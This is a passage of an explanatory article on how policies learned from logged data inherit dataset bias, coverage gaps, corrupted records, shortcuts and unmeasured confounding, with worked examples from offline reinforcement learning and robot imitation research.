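# How learned policies inherit bias and damage from their training data, and what checks before training can catch

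## Learning a policy from logged data

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. An engineer can write a thermostat's policy in a line or two, but a robot that folds laundry usually runs a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent traditionally learns to act by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. A policy can also be learned from a log, a fixed dataset of past behaviour, without trying any actions. The learner then has no other evidence of how its actions turn out, so gaps, misleading patterns and false entries in the log can all pass into the policy.

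### Records, episodes and returns

Each record in a log holds the state *s* the agent was in, the action *a* it took, the reward *r* that followed and the next state *s′*. Many papers call a record a "transition". The records of one attempt, from start to finish, make up an episode, or trajectory. A reward is a number that scores a single step, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Many formulations discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1.

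The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose the actions in the log. It may be a single expert, several hired operators with different habits, or an older version of the robot's software. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) allow for the possibility that it is unknown.

The simplest way to use a log is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning that copies the logged action for each logged state. Writing π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action *a* in state *s*, cloning looks for the policy that minimises

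−Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over all the records *i* in the log. The sum is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions that the log contains. Rewards appear nowhere in it. Cloning therefore rests on the assumption, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) spells out, that an expert produced the data. It remains the backbone of robot manipulation learning according to *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), which adds that recent systems and datasets of this kind take it for granted that the demonstrations are worth imitating.

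Offline reinforcement learning has a more ambitious aim: a policy with a high return, again from the log alone. It seeks the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the average E runs over the episodes that π itself would produce. The log holds episodes that the behaviour policy produced, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that mismatch. Many algorithms work through a value estimate, a learned guess at the return that will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward for the extra trouble is that the result can beat its source. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in a log full of good and bad behaviour, merely finding the good parts already yields a better policy than the one that generated the data. Levine and colleagues also describe recombination: a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions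 and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers could plausibly learn onion and carrot soup without new practice.

A very small log shows how the two methods differ. An agent faces the same situation 1,000 times and each time can go left or right. Each attempt lasts one step and earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Every record is therefore a whole episode, and the episode's return equals that single reward.

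| Action | Records | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 900 | 450 | 450 | 50% |
| Right | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Suppose that the true success rates are also 50% and 60%, so right is the better action. Behaviour cloning reproduces the proportions in the log, so the cloned policy goes left nine times in ten and succeeds 51% of the time, the same rate as the behaviour policy. An offline reinforcement learner that compares average rewards goes right every time and succeeds 60% of the time. However, its estimate for right is less certain, because 100 attempts give a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with less than two for left. This two-action log is the running example in later sections.

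### Why people train from logs

Learning a policy by trying actions can be too dangerous or take too much practice. In medicine, Levine and colleagues observe, clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and would not consider using a partially trained one. Hospitals already hold treatment histories that record physicians' choices. A car that learns by trial and error endangers people nearby. A robot arm in a laboratory can often practise safely enough, but a skill that works in every home needs a great deal of practice in many settings, so reusing old recordings is more appealing than starting again for each task. *RL Token* (2026) puts the human demonstrations behind large vision-language-action models, networks that take images and a written instruction and output movements, at tens of thousands of hours.

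In the classical set-up, a policy trained on logged data is deployed unchanged, but in robotics and language models, developers now often train it further on new experience. In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that the log can still limit what the policy learns at this later stage. If offline training gives a good action almost no probability, the agent rarely tries it later and so rarely discovers that it is good. They cite evidence from large models that later reinforcement learning often reweights behaviours the model already had and does not reliably find new ones. Further training online therefore only partly makes up for a poor log, and how much it helps depends on how much variety offline training left in the policy.

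### Why mistakes persist when the learner cannot act

A learned policy must act differently from the behaviour policy to do better, so the learner has to estimate results that the log does not contain. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions. If the value estimate for a rarely logged action is too high, an agent acting in the world would try the action, get a poor result and lower the estimate. An offline learner cannot try the action, so the error remains. Training also steers the policy towards actions with the highest estimated values, which favours those whose values are overestimated. The error then spreads because the algorithm computes the value of one state from its estimates for the next. The usual defence is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the log covers poorly.

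Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared a pair of learners to isolate the effect of acting. Both had the same network design and trained on the same batches of data in the same order, but only the active learner played the game and generated the data. Across 57 Atari games, the passive learner generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for the active one. On average, the two disagreed about the best action in more than three quarters of the states.

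In a second version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues froze a trained agent and let an exact copy continue training on data that the frozen original produced. The copy started out playing as well as the original, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. They attribute this mainly to the network extrapolating wrongly to actions that are rare in the data, an error the copy cannot discover because it never tries those actions itself. When the passive learner generated 10–20% of its own training data, the performance gap shrank substantially, and when it generated half, the gap closed. The experiment shows that plentiful data from a competent source are not enough by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about methods that build in caution, because these learners used ordinary value learning without pessimism.

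Cloning has no value estimates to inflate, but its mistakes can compound. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can put the robot in a position that no demonstrator was ever in. The new observation is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data that trained the policy, so further mistakes become more likely. Levine and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes. Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability *p* per step on states like those in the log, and an episode lasts *H* steps. Even if every logged action is optimal, the best general guarantee is C + H²p mistakes, where C is a constant. If an expert can also label the states that the learned policy itself visits, the guarantee improves to C + Hp. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, and ignoring C, this lowers the bound from 100 mistakes per episode, or one for every step, to 1.

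Those are worst cases, and many real tasks tolerate small errors. The better guarantee applies to DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes as a standard remedy. DAgger runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. It works because it collects new data instead of relying only on a fixed log.

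### Bias, damage and honest failure

A policy can go wrong even when every record in its training data is true, as in the Atari experiments and the cloning bound. It helps to treat this risk separately from the risk of training on false records.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the information in the log and the information the policy needs, even if every record is accurate. For example, if a hospital's physicians rarely gave a certain drug to patients over eighty, its records may be accurate and still contain almost no information about the drug's effects on those patients. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on large-scale robot data collection, describes a case in robotics. If the joints of the robot that collected the data have different zero positions from those of the robot in service, the recordings are misleading for the second robot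 even though they are accurate for the first. The two-action log is also biased, because nine tenths of its records concern the worse action. This is a bias in coverage, the set of states and actions that a log contains and how often each appears. Checking records one at a time will not reveal a bias, because the bias lies in how the records relate to the task.

A record is damaged when its stored values differ from what happened, whether by accident or tampering. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* gives the example of misaligned timestamps, which pair each stored action with a state from several frames earlier or later. The policy then learns to respond to a situation that had already passed or had not yet arrived. Bad hardware calibration has a similar effect, and in both cases the model learns the error as if it were a real pattern.

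*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) formally models damage to any part of a record, whether the state, action, reward or next state. Its example is a language model whose answers are rated by people, with the ratings used as rewards. An annotator may carelessly or deliberately give a harmful answer the higher score. The damaged share, ε, is the fraction of records in a log that are damaged. If ten of the thousand records in the two-action log were false, ε would be 0.01.

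Records of failure can be accurate and useful, though people cleaning a dataset may be tempted to delete them. For example, if a robot dropped a cup, a log that contains the drop and a reward marking it as a failure is worth keeping. Deleting failures can also create a bias. Removing the 490 failures from the two-action log leaves 450 successes for left and 60 for right. The success rates, which were the only evidence in favour of right, can no longer be calculated, and a policy cloned from the remaining records goes left 88% of the time.

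*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) shows how a policy can learn from failures on real robots. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then attempts tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, and a person sometimes steps in to correct a mistake. Each episode is labeled by its outcome. A second network learns from these episodes to judge how close the robot is to success, and the policy trains on both good and bad actions, with an extra input that marks which is which. On some of the hardest tasks, the full procedure more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Human corrections contributed too, so the gain does not come from the failures alone.

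Behaviour cloning uses no reward to mark actions as good or bad, so it copies a fumble as faithfully as a clean grasp. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* mentions that operators make small, useless adjustments and wobbles when the control system lags, and these enter the training data. The log records them accurately, but behaviour cloning wrongly treats them as examples to follow.

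### A warning from 2023

In *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models*, Ding, Che and colleagues (2023) propose a way to train policies that take a target return as an input. In a brief discussion of possible social harms, they warn that a policy from offline reinforcement learning relies purely on its dataset and so is open to any bias in it. They say their method generalises strongly to out-of-distribution situations, but that damaged data points may still influence it. As one mitigation, they suggest a sanity check before training to make sure the dataset is safe to use.

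Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) had made the first half of the warning a year earlier in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, noting that a policy held close to the logged behaviour may contain the biases of whoever collected the data. Ding and colleagues added that such a policy can generalise well and still be exposed to damage in the data, and they proposed a check. They propose it for damaged data points, but they do not say what it should contain or whether it should also look for bias. The passage reports no experiment, so it is better read as a statement of the problem than as evidence about a solution.

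In machine learning, "pre-training" means the first and longest stage of training a large model, the stage in which π∗0.6 learned from its demonstrations. A "pre-training check" here means an inspection of the log before a policy learns from it, at any stage. A team building such a model would have reason to run one before pre-training and another before each later round, since every round adds new episodes.

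## How one-sided data collection shapes the policy

Uneven coverage in a log harms the policy more under some learning methods than others. The two-action log is small enough that we can work out the differences by hand.

### One log, four learners

Behaviour cloning goes right 10% of the time, as the behaviour policy did.

Other methods imitate the log but take the desired outcome as an extra input, as the return-conditioned policies of Ding and colleagues do. At deployment the user asks for a good outcome. For the two-action log, this amounts to copying the proportions among the successes:

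P(right | success) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.51 ≈ 12%

The probability of choosing the better action is less than two percentage points higher than under cloning, because the coverage factors in the formula, 0.9 and 0.1, outweigh the difference in success rates. Even if right had succeeded every time, this policy would choose it only 18% of the time.

A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward ignores how often each action appears in the log and always goes right. This learner can choose badly when an action has very few records because, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, a poor action can then have the best average by luck. If right truly succeeded only 40% of the time and the log held five attempts at it, there would be a 32% chance of three or more successes, enough to make right look better than left.

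Pessimism protects against such luck. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the general rule: choose the action with the highest estimate after subtracting a multiple of its uncertainty. With *n* records of an action, uncertainty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a simple pessimistic score is the average reward minus c/√n, where *c* sets the degree of caution. In the two-action log the scores are

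left: 0.5 − c/30  right: 0.6 − c/10

Going right has the higher score until *c* reaches 1.5, a penalty of about three standard errors. Above that, the learner always goes left.

| Learner | Goes right | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 10% | 51% |
| Imitation conditioned on success | 12% | 51% |
| Highest average reward | 100% | 60% |
| Average minus c/√n, with c = 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Average minus c/√n, with c = 2 | 0% | 50% |

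In the case with five attempts, a learner with c = 1 would choose right only if all five had succeeded, which has a 1% chance of happening. The last row of the table shows the drawback of this protection. A very cautious learner settles on the worse action because the log covers the two actions unevenly, even though every reward in it is correct. If the log had held 500 records of each action with the same success rates, the two penalties would have been equal and the learner would have chosen right at any level of caution.

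*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids actions with little data even if their true value is high. But according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, the possible loss has a limit that depends on the uncertainty about the best action, so a pessimistic learner can do well without good coverage of all the others.

### Coverage over many steps

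In longer episodes, thin coverage late on can change choices made much earlier. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), a method that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes, works backwards from the last step and computes

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action *a* in state *s*, and Γ is a penalty that grows with uncertainty. The value of the next state includes the penalties from later steps, so an action with thousands of records can still receive a low value because it leads to states the log barely covers.

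Some algorithms exclude rare actions outright. Wu and colleagues allow only actions that the behaviour policy chose with a probability above some threshold. A threshold of 0.15 would rule out the action "right" in the two-action log, whatever its results. They also show that if the restriction changes the best attainable values by at most α in one round of updating, the final values fall short by at most α/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a small loss at each step could add up to as much as 100 times that amount over a whole episode.

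### Good policies from wrong rewards

If coverage has this much influence, a learner might sometimes do well on coverage alone. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the rewards in existing logs with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed.

They trained about 16,000 policies using five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are popular in practice, and the decision transformer imitates the logged actions, conditioned on a return. Fifteen of the logs came from D4RL, a standard benchmark in which simulated robots called hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah learn to move forward. Another fifteen came from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

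The table shows some of the D4RL results. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert. The "medium" logs come from a moderately good policy, the "medium-replay" logs come from several policies of varying quality, and the "medium-expert" logs mix medium and expert behaviour.

| Log | Algorithm | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
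| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | ATAC | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium | CQL | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | ATAC | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, every wrong reward produced a better policy than the true reward did. The true reward favors staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward penalizes both. Yet the policy trained on the negated reward stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the log. But on halfcheetah-medium-expert, wrong rewards produced policies that performed much worse than cloning. The algorithm also matters. With wrong rewards on walker2d-medium, ATAC remained useful, while CQL almost completely failed.

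The set-up helped the learners somewhat. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism for each log and each kind of reward, choosing the setting with the best true score in the simulator. The true reward therefore still influenced the result, and someone who has only a log could not tune this way. For the wrong-reward runs, they also deleted the records in which the hopper or walker fell, because otherwise falling would have counted as familiar behaviour. That deletion alone does not explain the hopper-medium result, since ATAC with the true reward scored 88.1 after the same deletion.

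### Why caution can replace a reward

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world, in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key and must avoid lava. In their log of 500 episodes, 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 run into the lava. An episode ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps are up. Cloning imitates the majority of episodes, so its agent runs into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI gets 0.92, the best possible return, whether it uses the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

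With all rewards set to zero, PEVI still chooses the route to the key, even though it has no information about keys or lava. It gives the lowest possible value to any state with no records at a given time step. The data contain no records after contact with the lava, so the lava state keeps the minimum value, and the backward calculation passes the low value to the steps that led there. The route to the key has records all the way to the end, so it keeps a higher value.

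"Survival instinct" is the tendency of pessimistic algorithms to stay within the log's coverage over the long run. Cloning lacks this tendency because it copies a familiar action at each step without accounting for whether the recordings end soon afterwards.

Li and colleagues then prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

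maximise E[r̃₀ + γr̃₁ + γ²r̃₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] = 0

Here r̃ is the reward recorded in the log, whether or not it is correct. The cost *c* is 1 when the agent takes an action that the data distribution never contains in that state, and 0 otherwise. Costs cannot be negative, so their sum is zero only if the policy never takes such an action.

The proof uses the fact that the log determines rewards only within its coverage, so rewards elsewhere could take any value. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm performs well under all of these possibilities, including a heavy penalty for every step outside the coverage. A policy can perform well under that penalty only by staying within the coverage. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms are sufficiently pessimistic, but their proofs do not include IQL or CQL.

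### When the bias in a log helps

Staying within the log's coverage is useful only if the behaviour there is good. Li and colleagues call this condition positive data bias, and they define its size using a class of possible wrong rewards. Among all policies that solve the constrained problem for at least one of these rewards, one has the lowest true return. If that return is *g* below the best possible return, the log has a positive bias of 1/*g*.

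The two-action log covers both actions, so a wrong reward can lead the learned policy to choose either one. The worst policy always goes left, which lowers the success rate by 0.1 and gives a bias of 10. If the behaviour policy had always gone right, *g* would be zero and the bias would be infinite.

The main theorem assumes that the log covers everything the best policy would do. If the log also has a positive bias and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, training on any reward in the class produces a policy whose true return is within about *g* of the best. The policy is also unlikely to leave the log's coverage. The remaining error shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism. So offline reinforcement learning can succeed if either the rewards are correct or the log is biased in a helpful direction. The theory ignores the difficulty of finding such a policy with a neural network, and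 that difficulty may explain some of the failures in the experiments.

Expert data are one source of positive bias. If the best policy produced the log, a learner can stay within the coverage only by behaving like that policy. Data from a non-expert can also have a positive bias, as the grid world shows, and expert data do not guarantee one. If an expert occasionally takes a terrible action, the coverage includes that action. Cloning would copy it only occasionally, but a learner with a wrong reward might choose it every time.

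A more common source is length bias, in which longer episodes tend to be better. People often stop recording when a robot falls, a safety operator intervenes or a time limit expires. This is a form of selection bias, because an episode's outcome affects how much of it is logged. In hopper-medium, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. Every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. Outside the expert log, halfcheetah policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning.

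The bias can depend on a minor recording convention. In the original Meta-World environment, successful and failed episodes both last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias. They changed the environment so that success ends an episode and the log marks the goal as a final state, which their theory treats as staying at the goal forever. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC then succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for cloning. On a bin-picking task, however, cloning reached 72% and ATAC only 41% with the true reward.

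People can also create a helpful bias on purpose. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe record from 16 logs in a safety benchmark and ran ordinary algorithms on the rest. One of these algorithms, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit in nine of the tasks without any explicit safety constraint. On four tasks that involve circling, its costs were about three to six times the limit. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

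Deleting the failures from the two-action log had the opposite effect because the log still covered both actions, but a learner could no longer tell how often each one succeeded. In the safety logs, the deleted states fall outside the data's coverage, so a pessimistic learner avoids them. A robotics team that keeps almost only successful episodes could therefore help one learner and mislead another.

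### When the bias in a log does harm

The same mechanism can prevent a policy from behaving well. Li and colleagues caution that a dataset's bias may conflict with what its user wants, and then even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. They also warn that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct social biases, such as those of gender and race.

This is because changing the rewards in the constrained problem changes the quantity to maximise but not the constraint, which contains no rewards. If the behaviour policy had gone left all 1,000 times, no change to the logged rewards would make a sufficiently pessimistic learner go right.

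Relabelling has more effect on actions that are rare but present in the log. In the actual two-action log, a learner with c = 2 goes left. Marking four of the 40 failures for right as successes would reverse its choice, but those four rewards would be false. Correcting the choice without false rewards would require more attempts at right or less pessimism.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar result for logs in which only some records have reward labels. It splits the bound on the policy's shortfall into a part due to the labels and a part due to the data. Labelling more records does not reduce the data part, which depends on which states and actions the log covers.

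In the earlier hospital example, physicians rarely gave a certain drug to patients over eighty. A pessimistic policy would tend to keep withholding the drug, even if every outcome in the log were scored correctly. This could protect patients if the physicians had good medical reasons, or continue an unjustified practice if they did not. The log may not record those reasons. The risk of social bias follows from the theory, but Li and colleagues did not test it on data about people.

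More varied data makes the policy depend less on past habits but more on its rewards. In the table's hopper results, ATAC trained with the true reward scored 101.5 on the varied medium-replay log and 84.8 on the medium log. With wrong rewards, it scored between 48 and 77 on the medium-replay log and above 90 on the medium log. A policy can stay within the coverage of a varied log in many ways, and the learner needs a good reward to choose among them.

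*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) supports both parts of this explanation in job scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. A conservative learner did better when trained on random schedules than on narrower data from good scheduling methods. The random data contained more alternatives, so the learner could distinguish poor choices from untried ones. This advantage shrank or reversed when the experimenters removed complete episodes or used a reward that did not match the goal.

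### Measuring bias with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues propose using wrong rewards as a test of the log. Train one policy with zero rewards, one with random rewards and one with negated rewards, then measure how well each performs on the true task. If J* is an estimate of the best possible return, the score is

J* / max{J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0}

A high score means that even the worst of the three policies is close to the best possible. For the two-action log, a pessimistic learner trained on zero rewards has only the penalties to compare, so it goes left. Negated rewards also favour left. The lowest success rate is 0.5, so the score is 0.6 / (0.6 − 0.5) = 6.

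With 100 as the best possible return, hopper-medium scores about 12 with ATAC and halfcheetah-medium-expert about 1.7. The expert logs for hopper and walker2d have infinite scores because every policy trained on wrong rewards reached at least expert level. The score depends on the algorithm as well as the log. For walker2d-medium, it is about 3.7 with ATAC and 1.0 with CQL. The score also doesn't show whether a log contains the biases that matter to its users. A hospital log could score well because physicians usually made good choices, even if they withheld a useful drug from a small group of patients.

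Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already reported that zero or constant rewards often worked as well as the true ones on D4RL. They found that rewards mattered more when the data were highly varied or came from several tasks. When a log yields good policies even with wrong rewards, a good policy is weak evidence of the quality of a reward learned from human preferences. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built new logs on which wrong rewards do not lead to good policies. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Meta-World logs from that collection for the same reason.

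These studies support the observation that some logs can produce good policies without useful rewards, though the newer Meta-World logs are examples that cannot. The studies support the full theory less strongly because they mostly use the effect to choose or interpret benchmarks, and all of them rely on simulated tasks.

Computing the wrong-reward score requires training at least three policies and measuring their true returns, so it cannot serve as a check before training. For each D4RL log and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues used eight ATAC runs for tuning and ten for the final result. Three wrong rewards therefore took 54 runs of about five and a half hours each, or roughly 300 hours of computing per log. Running the policies to measure their returns is also impractical where a bad one could hurt someone. Li and colleagues leave measuring positive bias without training to future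 work. Length bias is easier to look for before training because plotting each episode's return against its length requires no policy, but the rewards must be accurate enough to rank the episodes.

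## Misleading correlations and causes missing from the log

A policy can learn a false rule from a log that covers every action evenly and contains no false records. This can happen when something in the observations correlates with the right action but is not a reason for it, or when the people who chose the actions had a reason that nobody recorded.

### Features that accompany the right action

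*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. A network learns to drive by cloning a human driver from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions almost perfectly. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a policy that follows this rule does not stop for a pedestrian. Masking the dashboard forces the same network to learn from the view through the windscreen, and it then drives well.

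The brake light is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right action in the log but is not a reason to take it. The resulting fault in imitation learning is causal confusion, in which the policy treats a side effect of the expert's action, or something that accompanies it, as the cause of that action.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of a misleading correlation by adding the expert's previous action to the observations in two simulated control problems and three Atari games. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but worsened play.

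A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, shows the same pattern. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it covered only 54% of the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. Wang and colleagues had not set out to test for causal confusion, so attributing the result to it is an interpretation. Testing on held-out records could not have exposed the problem, because they come from the same expert and contain the same correlation.

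De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that needs information from outside the log. Any subset of an observation's *n* features might be the real causes of the expert's actions, so there are 2ⁿ possibilities, or 1,024 for ten features. They train one network that can act on any chosen subset, then find the right subset by running the resulting policies or by asking the expert about states where the policies disagree.

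*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls causal confusion a standing hazard of imitation learning. Its examples include driving policies that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped, and policies that repeat their previous action. Researchers have devised a separate fix for each case, but none has shown that their fix works for another case. In the robot controller the paper studies, part of the network can reproduce its training target exactly by copying an input. No amount of data removes this shortcut, because it solves the imitation problem perfectly.

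### How pooled robot data create shortcuts

The way a large robot dataset is assembled can create shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment (OXE), which pools more than a million episodes from many sub-datasets. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset. The images within each sub-dataset are far less varied than those in ordinary vision datasets, and images from different sub-datasets barely overlap. The background therefore identifies the sub-dataset an episode came from, which narrows down the task. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on OXE instead reached for a coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

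Xing and colleagues analyse a simplified case with two equally large sub-datasets. Let *u* stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and *v* for what does not, such as the camera viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset *u* and *v* are independent, and the two sub-datasets have no values in common. In the pooled data, the normalised mutual information between *u* and *v* is

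2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here I is the mutual information, H is the entropy in bits, and C is the sum of the entropies of *u* and *v* within both sub-datasets. A result of 0 means that viewpoint and task are unrelated, and 1 means that each determines the other. If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the result is 1, so a policy can ignore the instruction. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the result is one third. The viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset, but the policy needs the instruction to choose among its four tasks.

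Overlap between the sub-datasets also weakens the correlation. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound that falls to zero when the overlap is complete, but their proof holds only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose two laboratories use the same two cameras and the same two tasks, and each chooses camera and task independently. One uses the left camera in 90% of its episodes and has the robot lift a cup in 90%. The other uses the left camera in 10% and the cup task in 10%. The overlap is complete, yet 82% of the left-camera episodes in the pooled data show the cup task. A team that pools data therefore has to check that each camera and task appears in every sub-dataset and compare how often it appears in each.

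The size of the gap between sub-datasets may also affect which cue a policy learns first. In a linear model that starts from zero, doubling the distance between the sub-datasets' values of a feature roughly doubles the first update to that feature's weight. OXE's sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions, which may be why policies pick up the visual cue first.

### Which changes to the data helped

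Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulator where a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. One sub-dataset paired a range of camera viewpoints with certain bowl positions, and the other paired different viewpoints with different positions. The test swapped the pairings. At first the policies relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and then produced some successes in all three models tested, including π0, which had already been trained on a large body of robot data. Adding bowl positions helped the two models that take instructions as input, but not Diffusion Policy, which takes only images.

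More variety can also reduce performance. When the experimenters raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the success rate of one model, MiniVLA, fell to zero on the swapped test. Some OXE data accidentally link tasks to visual conditions in the same way. In a sub-dataset from Berkeley, people moving about changed the background while the task was also changing, so background and task became correlated.

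In an experiment on a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations with one object, filmed from the left, and 20 with another, filmed from the right. They then tested each instruction using the viewpoint from the other object's demonstrations. People watched the videos and scored each attempt from 0, for no sign of the shortcut, to 1, for clearly doing the task paired with that viewpoint in training.

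| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both sides | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The demonstrations with the third object included neither test combination. They helped because the same instruction now appeared with both viewpoints, which made the viewpoint a poor predictor of the task. The differences are large, but each condition had only ten trials.

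Xing and colleagues warn that adding data with the same fragmented structure can make generalisation worse. They recommend holding some factors fixed and varying the important ones independently. Their small-scale experiments support this, but they did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from all of OXE or try their repairs on a dataset of that size.

### A drug that looks harmful

Recording more of the scene or varying it better does not help if the reason for an action is missing from the log. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines an unmeasured confounder as a hidden factor that affects both the logged action and the reward or next state.

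Suppose a hospital treats 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients. Its doctors give a drug to 80 of the severely ill patients and 20 of the mildly ill ones. The log records whether each patient got the drug and whether they survived, but not how ill they were.

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 survive (50%) | 8 of 20 survive (40%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 survive (90%) | 64 of 80 survive (80%) |
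| All, as logged | 58 of 100 survive (58%) | 72 of 100 survive (72%) |

The drug raises survival by ten percentage points in both groups, but in the log it appears to lower survival by 14. The treated patients did worse because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Writing *u* for severity, the log gives

Σᵤ P(u | drug) × P(survive | drug, u) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%

while the effect of giving everyone the drug is

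Σᵤ P(u) × P(survive | drug, u) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%

The same calculation without the drug gives 60%.

A learner that picks the action with the best average reward would withhold the drug from everyone. It would predict 72% survival, but only 60% of patients would survive, compared with 65% under the doctors. Behaviour cloning would match the doctors' survival rate here by giving the drug to a random half of the patients. Pessimism would not help the reward-based learner, because the log contains 100 records of each choice, so the penalties for uncertainty are nearly equal.

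More records of the same kind would only make the learner more certain of the false rule. With 200 patients, the misleading gap of 14 points is about two standard errors. With 20,000 patients selected for treatment in the same way, it would be about 21 standard errors. Larger samples reduce random error, but the gap comes from how the doctors chose whom to treat.

### The assumption behind learning from such logs

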